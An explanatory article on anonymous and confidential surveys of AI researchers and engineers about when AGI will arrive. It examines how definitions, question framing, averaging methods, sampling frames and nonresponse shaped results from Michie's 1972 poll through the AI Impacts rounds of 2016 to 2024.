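# Anonymous surveys of AI engineers and researchers on when AGI will arrive, and how reliable insider forecasts are

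## What these surveys ask and what can go wrong

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. Research groups, companies and news outlets regularly ask the people who study or build AI when it will arrive, often promising not to publish their names. The answers they collected in 2026 differ so widely that respondents disagree even on whether AGI already exists. In an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in early October, 22.3% said it does, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when AGI would arrive. The panel is made up of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters, according to LEAP's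 *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. Their median answer was 2050, as Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, and some comes from how the questions define AGI. Cybernews counted as AGI any system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. LEAP's definition, in Lee's account, requires a system to beat the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. A researcher could therefore tell Cybernews that AGI already exists and tell LEAP that it will arrive in 2050, without contradiction.

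Every survey of this kind has a definition of AGI, a list of people to approach (the sampling frame), an invitation, a question format, and a rule for combining the answers into one forecast. Changing any of these can move the published date by years, even if nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

### Defining the event

The definition with the longest record in this field is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), used by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to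 assume that science would continue without major disruption. The wording goes back to the report on the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). It was based on an older expert survey and was meant to capture what people loosely call "human-level AI".

Requiring "every task" sets a high bar, because a machine that does nearly everything would not count as HLMI if people remained cheaper in even one trade.

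AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024, the 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. The two dates ought to be close, because HLMI is about tasks and an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If anything, FAOL should come first.

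Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not explain it, though they offered several guesses. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume undisrupted science. The FAOL question came after a series of questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), and thinking through real jobs may make people more cautious. Respondents may also have read FAOL as a question about adoption, although the wording rules that out. The last guess looks plausible because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, makes the same mistake, describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

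"AGI" is looser than either term. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that it began in technical papers and its meaning has shifted since. A date for AGI therefore means very little without a definition. But definitions don't explain all the differences between forecasts. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes, yet LEAP's panel gave the later date.

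### Two ways to ask for a date

An organiser can fix the probability and ask for the year ("By what year is there a 50% chance of HLMI?") or fix the year and ask for the probability ("What is the chance of HLMI within 20 years?"). Someone with a settled view should give matching answers to both. For example, a person in 2026 who thinks the chance reaches 50% in 2046 should also say that the chance within 20 years is 50%.

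The wording of a question can change people's forecasts, which is called a framing effect. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. They gave the other half three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked how likely HLMI was by each. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

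Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts. Grace and colleagues gave the two equal weight and arrived at 2047, then 24 years away. If they had used only one format, their headline estimate would have been roughly 2040 or roughly 2057, even with the same population surveyed in the same autumn.

Combining the answers takes a further set of choices. Each respondent to the AI Impacts surveys supplies three points, each a pair of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve through the points, using a standard family of curves, the gamma distributions, which start at zero and can stretch far to the right. For respondent *i* this gives a function F_i(t), the chance that the milestone arrives within *t* years. They then average the curves of all *n* respondents:

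F(t) = [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)] / n

The published date is the *t* at which the averaged curve F(t) reaches 0.5, which is easy to confuse with the middle respondent's own 50% year. If three people put their even odds at 5, 10 and 100 years, the middle answer is 10. But if each person's curve is exponential, the simplest gamma shape, the averaged curve reaches 50% at nearly 13 years, because the one very late answer delays it.

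"Median forecast" can mean either the year by which one forecaster sees a 50% chance of AGI, as in "her median is 2035", or the middle answer of a group. If five people name 2028, 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2100, the group's median is 2040. Informal polls sometimes use neither. At the Cerebral Valley AI conference, the organisers showed a median for some questions but a "top answer" for the AGI question, according to The Verge Today's *Cerebral Valley conference AI anonymous survey*. The most popular year can be far from the middle one when opinion is split.

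### Who the "AI engineers" are

News reports use "AI engineers" and "AI researchers" for at least three populations, and their views of coming systems differ a good deal.

AI Impacts surveys published researchers. Its 2023 sampling frame was everyone who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues, five conferences and one journal. Many of them are academics, though the frame includes company researchers who publish. They know the methods and where published systems fail, but they cannot see models that a company has trained and not released, or techniques that it keeps secret. Grace and colleagues also caution that expertise in AI does not bring any particular skill at forecasting.

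Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable models, and their staff can see some of what the published researchers miss, including unreleased models, internal test results and plans for the next training run. This knowledge covers the next system or two, mostly at one company, and is much less useful for predicting 2040. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Portfolio reports that company staff are probably under-represented in the latest AI Impacts round because their employers publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

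Another group is engineers who build products on models that others have trained. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presents a survey of 1,048 of them. Yaron is a partner at the investment firm Amplify Partners, which ran the survey with two software companies, Notion and Vercel. The largest groups were founders or chief technology officers (23%), AI engineers (19%) and full-stack engineers (12%), by Notion's count. These engineers see things that a laboratory researcher may not, such as what a model costs to run in a real product and how an agent strays from its task partway through. But they usually don't see a new model until its maker releases it. Many are also new to the field. Among respondents with ten or more years in software, 51% had worked with AI for three years or less, according to *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (Amplify Partners, 2026).

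All of these people are practitioners, meaning they work on AI for a living. Insiders are the much smaller group who work where frontier models are built or tested, and who may know things that are not yet public. A poll of product engineers is not evidence of what insiders think, even if it is reported that way.

People who believe that AGI is near have an extra reason to take a job building it, so a poll of only people in those jobs is biased toward early dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* recommends looking at AI researchers in general as one way to reduce this selection effect. However, most people in that broader group have never seen an unreleased model.

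### Who answers

A good sampling frame can still produce a poor sample, because most people ignore the invitation. For its latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis.

A low response rate skews the results only if the people who reply hold different opinions from those who don't. This is called nonresponse bias, and it can be large. Suppose half of the researchers on a list expect AGI by 2040, and they are more interested in the subject, so 15% of them reply, compared with 5% of the others. The overall response rate is 10%, and 75% of the respondents expect AGI by 2040.

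Organisers have some defences. The first AI Impacts team offered money for a completed questionnaire, which gives people with no strong feelings a reason to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed account of the 2023 round by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared response rates across groups of researchers and found them similar for most groups. This is only partly reassuring, because organisers can only compare traits they can look up for people who never replied, and they can't look up someone's opinion about AGI.

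An informal poll is one with no defined population, no published method or no check on who failed to answer. If an organiser posts a link or puts a question to a conference hall, nobody knows how many people saw the question and didn't answer, so the response rate can't be calculated. The result may still be interesting, but it describes only the people who answered.

### Anonymous, confidential and unnamed

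Survey answers are anonymous if nobody, including the organiser, can link them to a person, and confidential if the organiser can but promises not to publish names. An online form can be anonymous if it collects no names, addresses or other traces of the sender. A questionnaire sent to a known e-mail address, with a payment at the end, is more likely to be confidential, unless the organisers store the answers and addresses separately. The difference matters most to company staff, who may fear that their employer will learn what they said.

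Both differ from a journalist's unnamed source. A reporter who quotes "an engineer at a leading lab" knows who the engineer is, has usually chosen that person for having something to say, and can ask follow-up questions. The reader gets one opinion, possibly a very well-informed one, but can't tell how many colleagues share it. An anonymous survey can show how common an opinion is, but nobody can later ask a respondent how much they know.

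### Why an AGI date is hard to check

Election pollsters soon learn whether they were right, because the vote has a fixed date, officials count it, and the losers mostly accept the count. A few years later, the pollsters can try again. After many elections, we can measure their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often things happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them will happen.

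Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Even a single resolved forecast would be weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, since "a 50% chance by 2042" is compatible with AGI arriving in 2030 or in 2080.

A deeper problem is that people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Even a test score leaves room for argument. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system has to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that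 preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

Published predictions have the same gap. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is unusual in grading its own forecasts. It counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The final prediction in the 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". Lee complains that it comes with no definition, so nobody can say what would make it right.

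Some organisers ask about a human decision instead of a technical fact, because a declaration of AGI is easier to observe than general intelligence. Cerebral Valley asked when an independent committee of experts would declare AGI under a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Yaron asked whether a leading lab would declare it within five years, and 67% of respondents expected that one would. People can still dispute whether a declaration has happened, for example when a company president gives a personal view in an interview. A company can also have commercial reasons to declare early or late, so the 67% may reflect expectations about publicity as much as expectations about the technology.

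For one question, LEAP instead asked panelists to estimate what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's estimate was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario itself, then corrected it after a reader's criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. A panel vote can settle such a question, but a panelist who expects rapid progress and also expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a low estimate.

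## The Müller and Bostrom survey and the polls before it

Researchers have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for more than fifty years. The polls conducted between 1972 and 2018 are too old to represent current expert opinion. In the AI Impacts series, the 50% date moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round, according to AI Impacts' comparison of surveys. The old polls are still useful because they are small and simple, which makes it fairly easy to see how the choice of respondents changed the answer.

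### Michie's poll of 1972

Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who ran the machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, carried out the earliest known poll. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reports that he first tried his questions at a small conference at Lake Como in June 1972, then put them to 67 British and American computer scientists. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes these respondents as participants in a lecture series at University College London. But Michie's own description, quoted in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), doesn't mention lectures, only computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. He didn't explain how he chose them.

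Michie asked how many years it would take before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. Nobody chose 5 years, 1 person chose 10, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50. Müller and Bostrom print these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and gives the median answer as 50 years, or 2022.

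This group doesn't fit early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. Grace points out that fifty years was longer than the median wait in almost every survey up to 2015, which was typically thirty to forty years. But this group had no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years may have rounded up.

### Polls at conferences, 2006 to 2011

In 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark the field's first half century. The audience, which included prominent researchers and graduate students, voted with wireless devices. One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said more than 50 years and 41% said never. The organisers didn't publish the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who published them.

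Three years later, a survey of a different group produced very different answers. For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) questioned 21 participants at the 2009 AGI conference in Washington. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked in companies or independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney. They estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for human, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence.

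AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates for passing the Turing test of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for the third-grade milestone and 2045 for the Nobel milestone. Respondents disagreed about which milestone would come first. One argued that Nobel-quality science was easier than the Turing test, because a machine clever enough to pass the test would also have to hide how clever it was. Some asked what the Turing test meant, and the organisers told them to imagine an hour of conversation instead of five minutes.

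The difference in wording doesn't obviously explain the gap between the two conferences. AI@50 asked its audience for the "earliest" date, which ought to produce earlier answers, but their answers were much later. A likelier explanation is that people go to an AGI conference because they think AGI is achievable. AI Impacts considers the 2009 respondents "probably highly selected for being optimistic".

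Because this survey was not anonymous, the organisers could e-mail people afterwards to ask about their reasons, and 18 of the 21 replied. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom promised anonymity to the people they asked at a conference in Oxford in 2011, and 35 of them, or 41%, filled in a paper form. The respondents' median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. That was later than in the non-anonymous survey, but anonymity may have had little to do with it, since the questions also differed.

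### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller and Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a larger and more varied sample. In 2012 and 2013 they sent the same short questionnaire to four groups. The first was participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, most of whom did no technical work and many of whom doubted claims of easy progress. The second was participants in two AGI conferences held together in Oxford in December 2012. The third was members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

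Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because both were already associated with particular camps. They defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts later used the same term but set a much higher bar, requiring the machine to do "every task". One expert wrote back to Müller and Bostrom to complain that he couldn't say what a typical human was. They later regretted leaving "most" vague, since "most professions" could mean most job titles or the jobs that most people do.

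Respondents first chose from a list of research approaches that might lead to HLMI, partly to make them think about what it would take. Then, assuming that science would continue without major disruption, they named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. They could pick any year up to 5000, or tick "never". The table shows each group's median answers.

| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
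|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall 50% date of 2040 is the AGI group's date. The other three groups said 2048 or 2050, and without the AGI conferences the survey would have reported a year close to 2050. AGI attendees made up 20% of the people invited and 42% of the replies, so their enthusiasm for the questionnaire counted for a lot. (Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their replies once in each, so there may have been fewer than 170 respondents.)

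Still, a gap of eight to ten years is modest for groups with such different views of the field. The groups hardly differed on the year by which HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving, and the Greek researchers gave the earliest date. They differed more when Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The AGI group's median answer was 90%, while the other groups' medians were between 50% and 60%.

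The mean dates are much later than the medians because respondents could name a year thousands of years away but not one before 2012. The mean date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2081. For a 90% chance, 28 people ticked "never", and the published means leave them out. If the medians do too, as seems likely, the median date of 2075 for a 90% chance is too early for all respondents taken together. Some people also seem to have answered without much care. Nearly 18% ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only 4% ticked "never" for a 50% chance of it.

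The differences in response rates had practical causes as well as ideological ones. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that supplied the first two groups, so those participants knew who was asking. They announced the poll at the AGI meeting and sent it about ten days later, but the philosophy participants received it more than a year after their conference. The Greek researchers got a mailing list message from people most of them had probably never heard of.

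The invitation promised that answers would be anonymous. But everyone outside the Greek group received a personal link, and Müller and Bostrom used the links to see who had replied, so in practice the answers were confidential rather than anonymous.

### Dreyfus and the other people who didn't reply

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely or the idea confused would ignore the survey. Their letter asked recipients to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". This didn't persuade Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and had given a keynote at the 2011 philosophy conference. He wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and called it a waste of time.

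Dreyfus could have answered "never", but he objected to the questionnaire's premise, and another answer option would not have resolved that. One more late answer among the 43 replies from the philosophy group would hardly have moved the median, but 45 people in that group did not reply. If many of them agreed with Dreyfus, the published dates are too early for the group as a whole.

To find out, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal e-mail. Three gave in. The two highly cited authors turned out to expect HLMI very soon: working back from the published differences, their 50% dates averaged 2025, a quarter of a century before their group's middle answer. The philosophy participant was far more cautious than the middle of that group, with a 50% date late in this century or early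 in the next. (The paper gives this answer as 9 years before the group's mean and 55 years after its median, which don't lead to the same year.)

Müller and Bostrom reported finding no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but admitted that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. The three answers show that some people who ignored the survey expected HLMI early, but not how common such people were. If 70% of non-respondents expected later dates than the middle respondent in their group, three drawn at random would still include two or more early forecasters about 22% of the time. These three were also not a random draw, because the other 25 refused again, and anyone with Dreyfus's objections would probably have been among those 25.

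### Leaving out the AGI conferences

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni put a different question to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who are senior researchers. He asked when we would achieve superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% said 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years and 25% said never. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier survey, because "more than 25 years" covers everything after 2041. Someone who expected HLMI in 2040 and superintelligence a few years later would have given the same answer as someone who expected neither before 2200.

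*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) offers a closer comparison. Walsh suspected that the AGI respondents had made Müller and Bostrom's dates earlier, so in early 2017 he ran a survey with the same definition and three probabilities. He got answers from 200 authors at two mainstream AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of a news article about a program that had beaten top poker players.

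The AI experts' median dates were 2035 for a 10% chance, 2061 for 50% and 2109 for 90%. The roboticists gave 2033, 2065 and 2118. The lay readers gave much earlier dates of 2026, 2039 and 2060. At the 10% and 50% marks, Müller and Bostrom's respondents were closer to Walsh's lay readers than to his experts.

Walsh's AI experts put the 50% date 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents had. Respondents from the AGI conferences can account for only about half of that difference, because the other groups in the earlier survey said 2048 to 2050. The rest may come from how Walsh asked. His respondents first judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation, beginning with the ones he expected to be easiest to classify. This may have made them more cautious about "most human professions". They then chose from a short list of dates instead of naming any year. The last dated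 option was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never", so the medians of 2109 and 2118 fall in a range with no upper limit. Walsh says he interpolated between the nearest dates but doesn't say what date he used after 2100.

His samples also have unknown response rates. He kept sending questionnaires to roboticists until he had at least 100 replies, and he doesn't report how many AI authors he approached. The lay readers clicked a link at the end of an article about a machine's victory, and 85% of them had a degree, so they poorly represent the general public.

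Gruetzemacher and colleagues could test the effect of AGI conferences more directly, because they used the same questionnaire at both kinds of event. In summer 2018 they approached people at random at two mainstream conferences in Stockholm and at a conference on human-level AI in Prague, which included that year's AGI meeting. They collected 406 e-mail addresses from willing participants and got 164 complete questionnaires, 119 from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. These counts give completion rates of 42% and 37.5%, although the paper reports 37.5% and 50.6%. If the counts are right, the Prague participants were no more likely than the others to finish the survey.

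The questionnaire asked what share of the tasks people were paid to do could be performed by AI at least as well as by a typical human. It avoided every term for human-level AI. The median estimates were that AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks in 2018 and would be able to do 60% within ten years. For a 50% chance of AI doing 90% of the tasks, the median answer was 25 years if many specialised systems shared the work, and 32.5 years if a single broad system had to do it all. For 99% of the tasks, it was 50 years in both cases.

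Prague attendees expected every milestone sooner than Stockholm attendees did. In a regression that controlled for job, region and gender, they expected to wait a little under half as long for a single system that could do 99% of tasks, assuming the paper's logarithms are natural. They were also more certain, giving narrower ranges between their 10% and 90% dates. The difference was weakest for the easiest milestone, AI doing half of all tasks, where it fell just short of statistical significance. People who expect AGI soon may be drawn to such conferences, or working on AGI may lead people to expect it soon, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

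Gruetzemacher and colleagues also tried to check whether their respondents could forecast well. They asked for probabilities on four near-term events, including the arrival of highly autonomous cars and, in Stockholm, whether OpenAI would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. Of the 157 experts in the analysis, 41 gave at least one answer of exactly 0% or 100%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues took such answers as a sign of poor judgment in anyone without inside information. Allowing for this overconfidence hardly changed the gap between the conferences.

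## The AI Impacts surveys of published researchers, 2016 to 2024

The polls up to 2018 differed in their questions and respondents, so they can't show whether expert opinion was changing. AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions four times, each time surveying people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Between the first round in 2016 and the latest in December 2024, the year by which respondents as a group gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2042. For full automation of labor (FAOL), which sounds like much the same event, it moved from 2138 to 2098.

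### Recruiting and questioning the researchers

For the first two rounds, AI Impacts wrote to authors from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it invited a random half of the previous year's authors. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and tried to reach every author. Portfolio reports that the 2024 round drew on the same six venues.

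For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. Before inviting everyone, they tested the effect of payment by offering 5% of the list $50, or a charity donation of the same value, and offering another 5% nothing. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so Grace and colleagues extended the offer to the whole list, including those first offered nothing. Most recipients then got up to four reminders in the nine days before the survey closed.

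The organisers described the survey only vaguely in their e-mails, so that people's views about future AI wouldn't affect whether they took part. They also promised to anonymise the results. But each recipient had a private link, and a payment company sent out most of the rewards, so the answers were probably confidential rather than strictly anonymous.

| Round | Invited | Answered | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
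|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 invitation count is calculated from the number of responses and the response rate. The response rates are not quite comparable across years. The 15% for 2023 excludes 1,607 addresses that bounced, and including them would make it 14%. The 10% for 2024 includes people AI Impacts invited by mistake, who sent nearly a quarter of the replies. The response rate among the intended recipients could be higher or lower than 10%, depending on how many invitations were mistaken.

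Two of the dates differ by a year or two in other sources, which has no practical importance for forecasts this uncertain. AI Impacts first published the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, and it is still 2059 in Portfolio. Grace and colleagues explain that it moved to 2060 when they analysed the 2022 and 2023 answers together, because of small changes to their code and better data cleaning. The 2016 date for FAOL is 2138 in their preprint and 2136 in the peer-reviewed version, where they don't explain the change.

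No respondent answered the whole questionnaire. To keep it short, AI Impacts assigned most questions at random to part of the sample, so in 2023 the HLMI forecast is based on 1,714 people's answers and the FAOL forecast on 774. AI Impacts also randomly assigned each respondent one of the two date formats for the whole survey. This random assignment is one of the main strengths of the series, because if two versions of a question produce very different dates, the reason can't be that one version went to more optimistic researchers.

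### From three answers to one date

Grace and colleagues cleaned the answers before fitting a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. In 2023, they removed answers from 196 people whose probabilities fell over time, because the chance that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. They subtracted 2023 from answers in which people had typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years. They changed "never" to 100 million years, which kept sceptics in the calculation.

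The gamma curve for respondent *i*, which gives the chance that the milestone arrives within *t* years, has the formula

F_i(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θ^k)] × ∫ from 0 to t of x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

The analysts adjust two numbers, the shape *k* and the scale *θ*, to bring the curve close to the respondent's points, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. With only two adjustable numbers, the curve usually can't pass through all three points. When *k* is 1, the gamma curve becomes the exponential curve 1 − 2^(−t/m), where *m* is the number of years at which the respondent puts the chance at 50%.

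The published date is the point at which the average of everybody's curves reaches 50%. Suppose there are three respondents with exponential curves, and they reach 50% after 5, 20 and 80 years. The middle answer is 20 years and the mean is 35. The averaged curve reaches 50% at the time *t* that satisfies

2^(−t/5) + 2^(−t/20) + 2^(−t/80) = 1.5

which is about 17 years.

| Respondent's own 50% point | Chance within 17.3 years | Chance within 20 years |
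|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 91% | 94% |
| 20 years | 45% | 50% |
| 80 years | 14% | 16% |
| Average of the three | 50% | 53% |

Here the averaged date comes before the middle answer, but for three people who said 5, 10 and 100 years it comes after. The order depends on how far the other two people are from 50% when the middle person reaches it. In the table, that happens after 20 years, when the early forecaster is 44 points above 50% and the late one is 34 points below, so the average has already passed 50%. In the other case, it happens after 10 years, when the early forecaster is 25 points above and the late one is 43 points below, so the average is still under 50%.

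Averaging also produces a wider range of dates than most individuals have in mind. In the example, the averaged curve reaches a 10% chance after about 2 years and a 90% chance after about 142, while the middle respondent's curve reaches them after 3 and 66 years. A slow-rising curve for the whole group may therefore mean that each researcher is very unsure, or that fairly confident researchers disagree with one another. The real respondents disagree a lot, and the individual curves that Grace and colleagues plot cover almost every possibility. The band of statistical error around the average is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because the sample was larger, not because respondents agreed more.

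For FAOL, the choice of curve matters for another reason. The format with fixed years went no further than 50 years ahead, so in 2023 the people who got it said nothing about the period after 2073. The FAOL date of 2116 lies more than forty years beyond that. For half of the respondents, this part of the forecast comes entirely from the mathematical form of the gamma curve, which always climbs towards 100% in the end. (For HLMI the longest horizon was 40 years instead of 50, because of a mistake in an early round that AI Impacts has kept for consistency. The HLMI date of 2047 falls well inside that horizon.)

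### What changed between the rounds

Respondents as a group expected to wait 45 years for HLMI in 2016, 37 years in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The expected date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, and the wait got shorter mainly because six years had passed. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date became thirteen years earlier.

ChatGPT came out during those months, and the jump looks like a real change of opinion. The larger sampling frame doesn't explain it, because Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences used before, had opinions very similar to those of the full sample. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Among people who named years for fixed probabilities, a change that large would occur by chance about once in ten thousand times if opinion had stayed the same.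 People who got the other format, which tends to produce later dates, expected a wait of 34 years in 2023, which was still shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Both surveys included 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and on average the 50% date moved one year earlier. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. Most of these dates were already less than ten years away, so they could not have moved much earlier.

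Strangely, the 2023 respondents expected HLMI fourteen years sooner than the 2016 respondents had, but of the 18 tasks for which Grace and colleagues could compare dates, 15 had moved later and only 3 earlier. Researchers had apparently become more optimistic about machines doing everything, but less optimistic about many of the specific tasks in the survey. Some of the later dates were unavoidable, because a respondent who thinks a task is still undone after its forecast date has passed has to give a later one. That can't be the whole explanation, since the dates for automating surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople had not yet passed and also moved later. Among the jobs, only AI researcher had moved earlier.

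The date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2025 in the 2016 round, 2029 in the 2022 round and 2027 in the 2023 round. It moved two years later between 2016 and 2023 while the 50% date moved fourteen years earlier, so the averaged forecast became more concentrated.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the arrival of human-level AI indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, not far from the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly. This mildly supports the HLMI date, but the two figures aren't independent because they came from the same people. The projection also doesn't account for acceleration. 60% of respondents in 2023 said that progress in their area had been faster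 in the second half of their time there, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

Although researchers' forecasts of HLMI moved closer in 2023, their views about what would follow it barely changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI. The median chance of this happening within thirty years rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022, and was still 60% in 2023.

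### The gap between HLMI and full automation of labor

The FAOL date has been later than the HLMI date in every round, by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The gap has narrowed in years since 2022, but not in proportion. Respondents expected to wait 3.8 times as long for FAOL as for HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024. Both waits have shortened at about the same rate, so the two forecasts are about as inconsistent as they were in 2022.

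The gap still had no settled explanation by 2024. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts called the cause unclear but suggested that differences in definition and wording may contribute.

The possibility of a war or a regulatory ban stopping research probably explains little of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. One guess was that only the FAOL dates allow for such disruptions, because only the HLMI question told people to assume undisrupted science. In the 2023 survey, the chance of FAOL reached 10% in 2037. The chance of HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so a straight line between those points gives about 30% in 2037. For disruption to lower that 30% to 10%, respondents would need to believe there was roughly a two in three chance of a disruption that prevented full automation by then. Nothing else in the survey suggests that most of them believed this.

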